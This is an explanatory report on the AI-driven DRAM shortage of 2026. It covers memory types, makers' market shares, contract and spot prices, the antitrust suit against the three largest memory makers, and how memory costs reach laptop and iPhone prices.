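# The AI-driven memory shortage of August 2026: consumer prices and Apple's iPhone 18 Pro chips

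## What is DRAM, who makes it, and how is it sold?

The memory shortage of 2026 is a worldwide scarcity of DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. Companies building data centres for artificial intelligence bought a growing share of what the world's few memory makers could produce, leaving laptop and phone makers with limited supplies and high prices. Gangwar (2026), in *Planning to buy a new phone?*, reported that executives of Samsung, the largest memory maker, had told investors on 30 July that they expected the shortage to last through 2028. On 4 August Wang (2026), in *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory*, relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the three PC makers had begun using limited quantities of Chinese DRAM in some budget laptops sold outside the United States. On 6 August TechSpot's *Apple's A20 Pro production is going smoothly, except DRAM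 supply is bottlenecking* (2026) cited a report by the journalist Tim Culpan that processors for the next iPhones were held up at the chip manufacturer TSMC for lack of DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* gave their value in its headline, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo disputes that figure, according to tbreak. Shoppers were already paying more for phones and laptops. Semafor's *Major PC makers turn to China's CXMT amid memory shortage* (2026) reported that DRAM costs had risen threefold over 18 months and that some PC manufacturers were reusing outdated components in new machines.

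### What DRAM does in a device

When someone opens an app, the phone or laptop copies the program from storage into DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), where the processor reads and writes data while the app runs. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The charge leaks, so the memory must continually rewrite its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off. A device with too little DRAM slows down or closes background apps because it must keep fetching data from slower storage.

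That storage is usually NAND flash, which holds charge in a different kind of cell and keeps it without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte, so devices carry far more of it. A phone advertised with 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage has 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of NAND flash.

News reports often call both DRAM and NAND flash "memory", which can mislead because the two have separate markets. Prices for both were rising in October 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gave forecasts of a 10–15% quarterly rise for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except the stacked kind for AI processors) and 15–20% for NAND flash. By the end of November, the market research firm TrendForce had cut its NAND forecast to 8–13% and expected NAND prices to stop rising or fall slightly in early 2027, while DRAM would remain in short supply,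 according to 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

### The main types of DRAM

Laptops, desktops and ordinary servers mostly use DDR5, the current generation, or the older DDR4. In desktops and servers, this memory comes on removable modules, or "sticks", that people can buy and install themselves. Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, or mobile DRAM, which draws less power. Manufacturers solder LPDDR to the circuit board or package it with the processor, so the owner cannot add more later.

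High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processors that train and run AI models. IEEE Spectrum describes it as the industry's use of 3D packaging to get around slowing improvement in ordinary chips. A maker stacks several thin DRAM chips and connects the stack to the processor through a very wide channel, so data moves much faster than it could from a module elsewhere on the board. HBM uses more silicon per bit than conventional DRAM.

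Makers cut all of these types of chip from silicon discs called wafers and use much of the same equipment to produce them, so they can shift output from one type to another as profits change. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* describes such a shift. HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM, had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. When server DDR5 prices jumped in late 2025, TrendForce expected HBM3e to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026, and some suppliers moved capacity back towards DDR5.

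Manufacturers cannot switch a wafer to another type of DRAM once production is under way. Each type has its own circuit design and its own way of connecting to a processor, so a finished HBM stack cannot become phone memory, and a phone designed for LPDDR cannot use a DDR5 module. Laptops and servers use similar DDR5, however, so PC makers and cloud providers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres) compete for much the same product. NAND flash needs a different manufacturing process, and a surplus of it does little to help a phone maker that lacks DRAM.

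AI data centres buy all of these types. Fortune (2026) reported that one AI server needs roughly eight to ten times the DRAM of a traditional server, and 권 mentions a new module that puts low-power memory into AI servers too. Most of the boom in DRAM sales came from types other than HBM. According to estimates by the research firm Counterpoint, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), revenue from DDR memory grew sixfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and revenue from LPDDR nearly fivefold. HBM revenue almost doubled, so its share of all DRAM revenue fell.

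### Who makes it

Three companies earn most of the world's DRAM revenue, which TrendForce estimated at $192.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported that Samsung had 37.8% of it, its South Korean rival SK Hynix 28.7% and the American company Micron 20.6%, for a total of 87%. Gangwar puts their combined share lower, at nearly 75% of the world's supply, perhaps because that estimate measures the amount of memory rather than revenue.

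CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, ranks fourth. Counterpoint estimated that it had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. TrendForce put its share at 9.5% in the quarter before, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The two firms' estimates agree closely, as the table shows. The table's figures for 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

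| Maker | Q3 2025, Counterpoint Research | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research | Q3 2026, Counterpoint via 박 | Q3 2026, TrendForce via Evertiq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 25% | 29% | 28.7% |
| Micron | 26% | 24% | 21% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | 5% | 10% | 9% | – |
| Nanya | 1% | 2% | – | about 2% |

Nanya is the largest of three Taiwanese firms that make older types of DRAM. Its third-quarter revenue of $4.18 billion was about 2% of the market. Winbond had $1.49 billion, and PSMC had $200 million from its own products. All three grew faster than the market because the large makers have been moving to newer manufacturing processes and no longer meet all the demand for DDR3 and DDR4. Televisions, routers and many cheaper devices still need these chips.

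These are shares of revenue, so they can change even if a company ships the same amount of memory. CXMT's share fell by a point between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the company reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times that of a year earlier, according to accounts cited by 박. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure as competitors ship HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation of HBM. A laptop maker could infer little about the supply of ordinary DDR5 from that decline. The order at the top is also fairly recent. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix still led Samsung by 33.2% to 32.6%, according to TrendForce (2025).

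### Contract prices, spot prices and long-term agreements

Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which a memory maker and a large customer such as HP agree on for a month or a quarter. The best-known estimates of these prices come from DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce that surveys buyers and sellers. According to its *Price Information Center*, the deals are confidential and vary by customer and volume, so DRAMeXchange publishes only a high, a low and an average. It updates PC memory figures monthly and mobile DRAM figures quarterly.

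The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market. DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* estimates that only 5–10% of production is sold this way, mainly to companies such as Kingston and ADATA that assemble memory modules, with brokers and distributors trading among themselves. Spot quotes come out three times a day, so they produce frequent news about a small part of the market. In a shortage, the spot price is normally above the contract price because late buyers bid for the remaining supply. In a glut, it can fall below the contract price as holders of unwanted stock sell at a loss.

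Contract and spot prices can be very far apart. In February 2026, a 64 GB DDR5 server module cost $820–950 on contract and $2,200–2,500 on the spot market, according to GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026). Anyone quoting the spot price would have overstated what a large customer paid by a factor of two or three.

Spot and contract prices can also move in opposite directions. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported falling spot prices, with some 32 GB DDR5 kits for home users down by as much as 30%, while TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by another 58–63% in the second quarter. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) explained that high prices had put off retail buyers, which pulled spot prices down, while supply to large customers remained tight. PC makers buy on contract, so the fall in spot prices was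 not a good reason to delay buying a laptop.

The reverse happened in July 2019. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) recorded that spot prices rose by 24% on average, while the contract price of a mainstream 8 GB DDR4 module fell from $28.50 to $25.50. The spot market was too small to absorb the makers' stock. TrendForce repeated in November 2025 that contract prices are the better guide, although it sells data on both.

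Spot prices and contract price forecasts diverged again in late November 2026. 권 reported that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip had slipped by 0.71% to $60.33 on the spot market and an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip by 0.95% to $42.71, while TrendForce still expected contract prices to rise. That is about $3.80 per gigabit for DDR5 and $5.30 for DDR4, so the older memory was more expensive. Counterpoint's average for all DRAM sold in the third quarter, including HBM, was only $1.90 per gigabit.

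A third arrangement, the long-term agreement (LTA), has spread during the shortage. It commits a memory maker and a customer to certain volumes for several years and often limits the price. TrendForce estimated, according to Evertiq, that by December 2026 price ceilings in these agreements covered nearly half of all the DRAM customers were buying. This was one reason TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by only 10–15% in the fourth quarter. It seems that a company without a ceiling could therefore face a steeper increase than the average. DRAMeXchange's published contract prices exclude special deals between makers and a few strategic customers, so they may not reflect what some of the largest buyers pay.

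Prices that headlines describe as "slowing" can still be rising. TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 58–63% in the second quarter of 2026, 13–18% in the third and 10–15% in the fourth. If all three forecasts are right, prices would roughly double between March and December.

### Why the industry swings between glut and shortage

For decades, computer memory got cheaper nearly every year, and Fortune calls it the cheapest part of a computer to upgrade. The decline was uneven, though, and DRAM makers have gone through repeated booms and busts because supply is slow to respond to price changes and demand responds little.

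Memory makers cannot increase output much in the short run, even when prices are high. They can get more chips from existing lines by moving to a finer manufacturing process, but a large increase requires a new factory. Samsung's executives said on the July call that production often begins more than three years after construction starts. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to open only in 2028. Companies tend to approve new factories when prices are high, because they have the money and customers are pressing for more supply, and their rivals do the same. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* describes how the new capacity then usually arrives at the same time and can flood the market.

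Cutting output is also hard, because most of the cost of a DRAM chip is in the factory and its machines, which the owner has paid for whether they run or not. As long as a chip sells for more than the cost of its materials, power and labour, a maker loses less by producing than by standing idle. Each company would also prefer that its competitors make the cuts. So production continues after demand has weakened, and unsold chips pile up.

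Buyers have no substitute for DRAM. A laptop does not work without it, so a manufacturer short of memory chips will pay a great deal for them rather than be unable to sell the screens, batteries and processors it has already bought. But cheap memory persuades few people to buy a second laptop. Because neither production nor purchases adjust much, a modest mismatch between them causes a very large change in price.

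In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of DRAM, measured in bits, grew by only about 4%, while revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint estimates that 박 reported. Higher prices accounted for nearly all of the revenue growth. Jeongku Choi, an analyst at Counterpoint, said customers were focusing on securing supply rather than bargaining. CXMT reported a gross margin of 89.5%, so its production costs were little more than a tenth of its sales.

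The same mechanism worked in reverse in the slump of 2022–2023. People had bought many computers and phones during the pandemic and did not need to replace them soon. Device sales fell in 2022, but manufacturers already had memory in stock and the factories kept producing more. By the first quarter of 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, about seven months' worth, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Prices collapsed, and memory makers cut production and investment in new capacity. Stocks returned to normal by 2024. TechInsights regards today's shortage as in some ways "a classic reversal" of that glut, though AI demand has made it much larger than an ordinary upswing. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, call it a once-in-four-decades shortage.

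## Why did AI data centres leave too little memory for laptops and phones?

The processors that run AI models, called accelerators, need HBM because ordinary memory cannot supply data quickly enough. A large language model's learned values often take up hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the accelerator reads much of that data for every word or word fragment it produces. *Total Recall*, a report by Naji for the investment bank William Blair, puts the speed of one HBM3e stack at 1.2–1.3 terabytes per second, compared with 50–100 gigabytes per second for a DDR5 module. An accelerator that relied on DDR5 would be idle most of the time. Companies building AI data centres therefore ordered HBM even when it cost several times as much per gigabyte as other DRAM, and memory makers shifted wafers to HBM production.

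### How much ordinary memory does HBM displace?

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same number of bits. Micron gave investors this rounded figure in December 2025, according to *Micron Q1 FY26*, a set of third-party notes on its results. The figure comes from one company and is now a year old. The ratio may differ for HBM4, which makers have since begun shipping.

Stacking is part of the reason. Each layer needs metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, to carry power and signals to the layer above, and these take up room that memory cells could have used. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compared two SK Hynix products and found 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre in a DDR4 chip and 0.16 in an HBM3 chip, a ratio of about 1.85 to 1. Micron's figure is higher, probably because of waste, since one bad layer or joint can spoil a whole stack, and because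 of differences between generations.

Suppose the industry runs 100 wafers, all making conventional DRAM, and each wafer yields three units of memory, for a total of 300. It then moves 10 wafers to HBM, which yield one unit each at a ratio of 3 to 1. The other 90 wafers still make 270 units of conventional DRAM. Total output falls to 280 units, a drop of about 6.7%, and conventional output falls by 10%.

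The 10% loss depends only on how many wafers move, so it would be the same at any ratio. The ratio matters when a customer orders a fixed amount of HBM. At 3 to 1, an accelerator with 200 GB of HBM uses as much wafer area as 600 GB of DDR5, which is enough for 37 laptops with 16 GB each.

However, equipment limited how quickly makers could shift capacity from other products to HBM. SemiAnalysis identifies the machines that make HBM's vertical connections as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines.

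### Why did ordinary server memory run short as well?

HBM alone doesn't explain the shortage, since sales of DDR memory grew much faster than HBM sales. Much of that growth came from demand for memory to use with CPUs, the ordinary processors that work alongside the accelerators and in separate servers.

One cause is AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running code and querying a database. The model runs on accelerators, but most of the other steps run on CPUs, which use server memory modules called RDIMMs. These have an extra component that lets a server hold much more memory, but they use the same basic DDR5 chips as a PC's memory.

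AI systems also use more CPUs than before relative to graphics processors (GPUs, the most common accelerators). TrendForce described a shift from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards at least one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. The rack therefore has 36 CPUs for its 72 GPUs, compared with nine at the one-to-eight ratio. If each CPU came with the same amount of memory as before, the rack would need four times as much CPU memory. Some of the extra demand falls on phone memory, as TrendForce lists LPDDR5X, a current type of mobile DRAM, among the products that AI servers use more of.

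These purchases had already broadened by the end of 2025. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reported that cloud providers were expanding from AI servers into general-purpose ones as AI companies shifted more of their computing from training models to running them. Cloud providers had mainly wanted HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest RDIMMs, but now they were ordering RDIMMs of several sizes, which put them in more direct competition with PC makers.

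By October 2026, even the favoured customers could not get all the memory they wanted. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), which summarises TrendForce's research, reports that cloud providers and server makers ordered still more memory for AI agents because server CPUs had become easier to get. Memory makers increased the share of smaller RDIMMs in their output, but they lacked the components and the packaging and testing capacity to fill the orders.

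### Where did makers send their wafers?

Memory makers compare how much revenue a wafer would earn from each product, and that comparison shifted towards DDR5 during the shortage. A wafer of HBM holds only a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5. When HBM3e sold for four to five times the price of server DDR5 per bit, an HBM wafer still earned roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue. At the one to two times that TrendForce expected by the end of 2026, it would earn only a third to two-thirds as much. These figures exclude the cost of stacking, which would make HBM less attractive.

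This explains why some suppliers moved capacity back to DDR5. In January, analysts whose forecasts S&P Global (2026) collected already expected revenue per bit of conventional DRAM to rise by 116% at Samsung and 78% at SK Hynix in 2026, with much smaller price gains for HBM.

This brought little relief to PC and phone makers, because the recovered capacity went mostly to servers. Evertiq reported that memory makers allocated their additional output in the second quarter of 2026 mainly to server products. For the whole year, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that HBM and RDIMMs would account for 51% of all DRAM bits. Their share of wafers must be higher, since each bit of HBM uses more silicon. PCs and phones had to share the rest with graphics cards, televisions, network equipment and the low-power memory going into AI servers.

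The shift in supply to servers is clearest in phones. Manufacturers were making fewer phones by the autumn, which would normally leave mobile DRAM to spare, but 蘇 reported that their allocations were still tight because memory makers kept shifting capacity to servers. In the PC market, memory makers were still delivering the quantities they had agreed for 2026 with PC and module makers, quarter by quarter, and the larger reduction could come in 2027. PC makers kept buying heavily in anticipation, which supported prices.

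Device makers also looked for ways to save money. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) noted that buyers were turning to modules with less memory. According to 蘇, some PC brands considered going back to GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, but suppliers were already withdrawing it. Output of its replacement, GDDR7, was limited because the most advanced production lines were making server DRAM.

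### Why did a small shortfall raise prices so much?

TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply in 2026 would fall only about 1–2% short of demand. Even a gap that small can multiply prices, because the price has to rise until buyers cut their purchases enough to match supply. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers reduce their purchases by 1% each time the price goes up by half. Closing a 2% gap then takes two such increases, and the price ends up 2.25 times as high.

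TrendForce's estimate probably also reflects demand after some buyers had cut back, so the gap would have been larger at 2025 prices. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand, a much larger shortfall, according to the same notes that give its wafer ratio. The two figures measure different things, and TrendForce's is the better guide to the whole market. One supplier's order book can exaggerate a shortage because worried customers ask several suppliers for more than they need.

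Cloud providers could outbid most other customers for memory. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Micron’s Market Share Climbs* (2025) found that cloud providers were fairly flexible about price, which forced other buyers to raise their offers. Memory makers had almost no stock left by then, so buyers had to compete for new output. A company that expects a data centre to earn money for years has far more room to pay higher prices than a maker of cheap phones.

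### How far did contract prices rise?

DRAM prices were already rising before autumn 2025, when the steepest increases began. TrendForce first forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 45–50% in the fourth quarter. It later put the increase in DRAM prices at 53–58%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, compared with about 35% in the worst quarters of earlier booms. TrendForce also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026. In January it expected an increase of more than 60%, and by late February it expected 90–95% for conventional DRAM, or 80–85% with HBM included.

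Sources differ considerably on how much contract prices rose in the second and third quarters. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) carried a summary of press reports, cited by TrendForce in October, that put the rise at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. TrendForce's own forecasts, shown in the table below, had been much lower. In July, TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected the increases to slow because makers of consumer devices were reducing their orders and prices were already high.

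The table shows these alongside TrendForce's industry revenue figures. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the second-quarter figures. All percentages are changes from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Contract prices, TrendForce | Contract prices, reports via Eastmoney | DRAM revenue, TrendForce | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | – | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
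| Q4 2025 | +53–58% | – | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% (forecast) | – | about $97 billion | about +81% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | about +80% | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | about +40% | more than $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

The revenue figures cover all DRAM, including HBM, and depend on both shipments and prices. TrendForce's price forecasts from 2026 in the table cover only conventional DRAM. The 80% and 40% figures come from press reports that TrendForce passed on, not from its own survey, and may apply only to particular suppliers or products.

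Judging roughly from revenue, the reported 40% price increase cannot have applied to the whole DRAM market, although it could be right for part of it. DRAM revenue rose by 24.5%, and the average price cannot have risen by more than that unless shipments fell. Counterpoint reported that shipments grew slightly. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 43.4% in the third quarter, Samsung's by 19.4% and Micron's by 10.4%, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. SK Hynix's average selling price also rose the most of the three, because it charged North American cloud providers sharply higher prices.

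However, TrendForce's July forecast may have been too low. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reported that North American cloud providers placed extra orders for RDIMMs (server memory modules) after they had finished negotiating long-term agreements, and that these orders became the main cause of the quarter's price rises. Conventional contract prices most likely rose by somewhere between TrendForce's 13–18% and the 40% in the press reports, with cloud providers' server memory towards the upper end.

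Press reports imply that contract prices were about 2.5 times as high in the third quarter as in the first, while TrendForce's forecasts imply about 1.9 times. Compounding all the TrendForce figures in the table from the fourth quarter of 2025 gives a five- to sixfold increase in a year. Revenue grew less, to about 4.7 times its level a year before. DIGITIMES's *DRAM市場3Q26營收年增369% 三星市佔38%居冠* (2026) reported almost the same revenue growth from Counterpoint's separate count, so the estimate does not depend on one firm's method.

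DRAM revenue also grew faster than forecast. In January, TrendForce expected $404.3 billion for the whole of 2026, and in May it raised this to $618.7 billion. Revenue for the first three quarters was about $444 billion, already more than the January forecast for the full year. For comparison, TrendForce's *DRAM Industry’s Revenue Rose by Nearly 20% QoQ for 3Q23* (2023) reported revenue of $13.48 billion for the third quarter of 2023, during the slump.

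### How much of cloud providers' spending goes on memory?

Cloud providers paid these prices too. In August, TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* that DRAM and NAND flash together would make up 47% of major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Capital spending is what the companies invest in data centres, servers and other lasting equipment.

The 2026 estimate is based mainly on rising prices. TrendForce calculated that contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025 and expected them to rise by about another 270% during 2026, which would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. For data-centre solid-state drives, it calculated a rise of 35% and expected a further 235%, which would make them about four and a half times as expensive as in mid-2025. TrendForce expected total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and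 by another 50% in 2027.

The 2027 figure is more speculative. TrendForce assumed that the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, would grow by 27%, and that HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140%. A price increase of that size would make sense, because makers have less reason to produce HBM if they can earn more by using the same wafer for DDR5, so they can ask HBM customers to make up the difference.

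For every $100 that cloud providers invest in 2026, TrendForce estimates that $47 will go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would invest $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Spending on everything other than memory would therefore fall slightly, while the total grew by half. That is possible, but it would be a strange way to build data centres, which suggests that the companies would look for savings before paying so much.

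TrendForce expects that some companies might put less memory in each system or use chips that need less HBM. But the estimate could still hold if prices rose more slowly than in 2026. Prices climbed throughout that year, so buying memory for a full year at December prices would cost much more than it did in 2026.

The 47% also means that some of the extra money cloud providers are spending on AI covers higher memory prices and buys no additional computing. Growth in their capital spending therefore overstates how fast demand for chips is growing.

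### Did the makers hold back supply?

According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026), 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in California on 25 June 2026, accusing them of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. The plaintiffs accept that AI raised demand but, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*, claim that the three companies made the shortage worse by fixing supply and prices.

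The memory makers cut production during the slump. SK Hynix and Micron announced reductions within three weeks of each other in late 2022, and Samsung followed on 7 April 2023. The industry then had about seven months' worth of unsold memory, so each company had a clear reason to produce less, whatever its rivals did.

Those years still matter because new factories are slow to begin production. A plant meant to relieve the shortage in mid-2026 would have needed to start construction by about mid-2023, when prices had collapsed. In November 2025, TrendForce reported that Samsung planned to invest $20 billion in DRAM in 2026, up 11%, and SK Hynix $20.5 billion, up 17%, with much of it going to HBM. But the makers had little cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chips are made, and Micron was waiting for a new American plant that would not open before 2027. TrendForce expected the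 extra investment to add very little to the number of bits produced in 2026.

Memory makers do not seem to have been hoarding finished chips, either. Hoarding would have raised their inventories, but TrendForce described these as almost depleted in November 2025 and at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026. If makers held back supply, they must have done it through decisions about factories and products.

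The lawsuit focuses on those decisions. The complaint alleges that Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants, and that all three makers decided between April and June 2025 to wind down mainstream DDR4 while customers still used it widely. All three signed long-term contracts for HBM, but Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused such agreements to major customers for conventional DRAM. On 3 December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand of 30 years. The complaint also alleges that in January 2026 the three adopted nearly identical questions for vetting customers. According to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026), the questions covered how customers planned to use the DRAM they were ordering. The plaintiffs argue that in a competitive market at least one maker would have expanded output to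 win sales, forcing the others to respond.

In September the makers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the plaintiffs were repeating failed claims and that the new allegations about the AI boom did not fix them, according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026). They called booming AI demand an "obvious and non-conspiratorial explanation" for the customer questions and said they had left DDR4 on different timelines.

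The earlier case concerned 2016–2018, when Samsung limited its supply, its two rivals soon did the same, and prices rose, according to Midpage's *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics*. A judge dismissed the suit in 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal in 2022. PYMNTS's *Samsung and Co Win Antitrust Appeal Over Memory Pricing* reports that the court found a conspiracy no more plausible than similar companies adopting parallel strategies in a concentrated market.

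That distinction is also central to the new case. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, but it allows a company to watch its rivals and independently make the same choice, even when all of them profit and customers pay more. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must therefore present additional facts that would be hard to explain unless the companies had agreed.

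On 14 November Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead. She agreed with the makers that the move to HBM alone proved nothing, because the complaint described HBM as more profitable when the shift began. She set aside the allegations about DDR3, which Micron had kept producing, and gave no weight to meetings at trade conferences. But she found that the long-term HBM contracts, the closure of Crucial, the delayed factories and the exit from DDR4 together plausibly suggested an agreement. She gave heavy weight to the vetting questions, which the makers had attributed to AI demand but introduced in January 2026, years after the boom began.

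At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are. Later events also make some of them look weaker. Makers moved capacity back to DDR5 when it became more profitable, which they would probably not have done if they wanted to keep conventional memory scarce. They also signed long-term agreements for server memory during 2026, so even if they refused such contracts at first, they later accepted some. The delayed factories are harder to explain innocently, at least if the makers postponed them after demand had recovered. Samsung and SK Hynix were also among the companies that pleaded guilty to cartel behaviour between 1998 and 2002, according to TechSpot.

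The shortage came from both AI demand and the makers' caution. The cuts after the slump left the industry with little spare capacity, and the rush of orders from cloud providers then turned a tight market into a severe shortage. Caution alone would not have produced the price rises of 2026, since the first cuts came about three years before the steepest increases, but it helps explain why output could not rise to meet demand. All of this could have happened without an agreement between the makers, and the public evidence does not establish that there was one. Internal documents could establish it, if the plaintiffs obtain them. The makers' formal answers to the complaint are due on 7 December 2026, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

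## How does the price of memory reach the price of a laptop or phone?

When contract prices for memory rise, PC and phone makers pay more well before their customers do. A maker agrees on a price with its memory supplier, keeps the chips in stock until it needs them, and builds them into a device with the other parts. The total cost of the parts, including memory, is called the bill of materials. The maker adds its other costs and a profit to this total to set its selling price, and often sells the device to a retailer that adds its own margin. These companies can delay a price increase, absorb some of it or add to it.

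### Why do shop prices lag behind contract prices?

On HP's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 24 February, executives said the company had long-term agreements for all the memory it expected to need in its fiscal year (November 2025 to October 2026). The agreements secured supply but not prices, which HP set with its suppliers on a rolling basis. Karen Parkhill, the chief financial officer, said memory costs had roughly doubled from one quarter to the next. She expected the largest effect on HP in the second half of the fiscal year.

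Much of the delay comes from existing stock. A maker that bought memory before prices rose can keep building devices at the old cost until those chips run out. The finished devices then sit in warehouses and shops, which adds to the delay. In September, TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026) reported that laptop brands had bought components early and were using this cheaper stock to limit price increases and protect their margins.

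TrendForce expected laptops with high-cost parts to replace older inventory only in the fourth quarter of 2026, 蘇 reported, and PC makers could still fill orders with laptops they had built in the first half of the year. Someone who bought a laptop in October may therefore have got memory at a price the maker had agreed in the spring. Phone makers had already used up their cheap mobile DRAM by then, though they still had older stocks of storage chips.

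How soon buyers see a new price also depends on how the device is sold. Ketan Patel, who runs HP's PC business, said new prices took effect immediately in some sales channels and after "a few months" in others. An online shop can change a price overnight, but a company or school with a supply contract may have a fixed price until the contract ends.

However, sellers can raise prices before their own costs rise. HP was already raising prices in February, before the largest cost increases arrived, and some consumers had bought PCs in December to avoid paying more later. Competition probably stops most brands from charging the full replacement cost immediately, since a rival with cheap stock could undercut them. Once every brand has run out of cheap stock, that threat is gone, so shop prices can keep rising after contract price increases slow.

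When contract prices eventually fall, shop prices should lag too, because makers will still have expensive memory to use up. Shop prices can also fall temporarily while memory gets more expensive. In late November, *HP Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that HP planned more promotions to clear inventory after consumer demand weakened.

### How much of a device's cost is memory?

Most published figures for "memory" in a bill of materials include NAND flash as well as DRAM. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) estimated that the two together normally make up about 15% of the cost of a laptop's parts, and projected a share above 30% for the first quarter of 2026. According to HP's own figures, reported in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026), memory and storage rose from 15–18% of its PC parts costs at the start of the fiscal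 year to close to 40% by the final quarter. If HP's other parts cost the same as before, it was spending three to four times as much on memory and storage for each PC.

In December 2025, TrendForce estimated that memory usually made up 10–15% of a phone's parts cost. The following March, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) estimated memory's share at 43% for a cheap phone. It projected that by the second quarter DRAM would make up 23% of a flagship's parts cost and NAND flash 18%. The table's pre-shortage share for flagships comes from Counterpoint Research's *Accessible flagship smartphones might be the best value for consumers in 2026*, which put memory at up to 40% of the parts cost of a phone with an $800 wholesale price, three times the share a year earlier. The iPhone figures come from TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected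 to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026).

| Device | Share before the shortage | Share in 2026 | Source of 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone, wholesale price under $200, 6 GB DRAM and 128 GB storage | 10–15% (phones in general) | 43% in Q1 | Counterpoint Research |
| Flagship phone, wholesale price over $800, 16 GB and 512 GB | about 13% | 41% in Q2 (projected) | Counterpoint Research |
| iPhone Pro, 256 GB storage | about 10% | about 34% in Q3 | TrendForce |
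| Mainstream laptop, $900 | about 15% | above 30% in Q1 (projected) | TrendForce |
| HP's PCs | 15–18% | close to 40% in August–October | Alspach |

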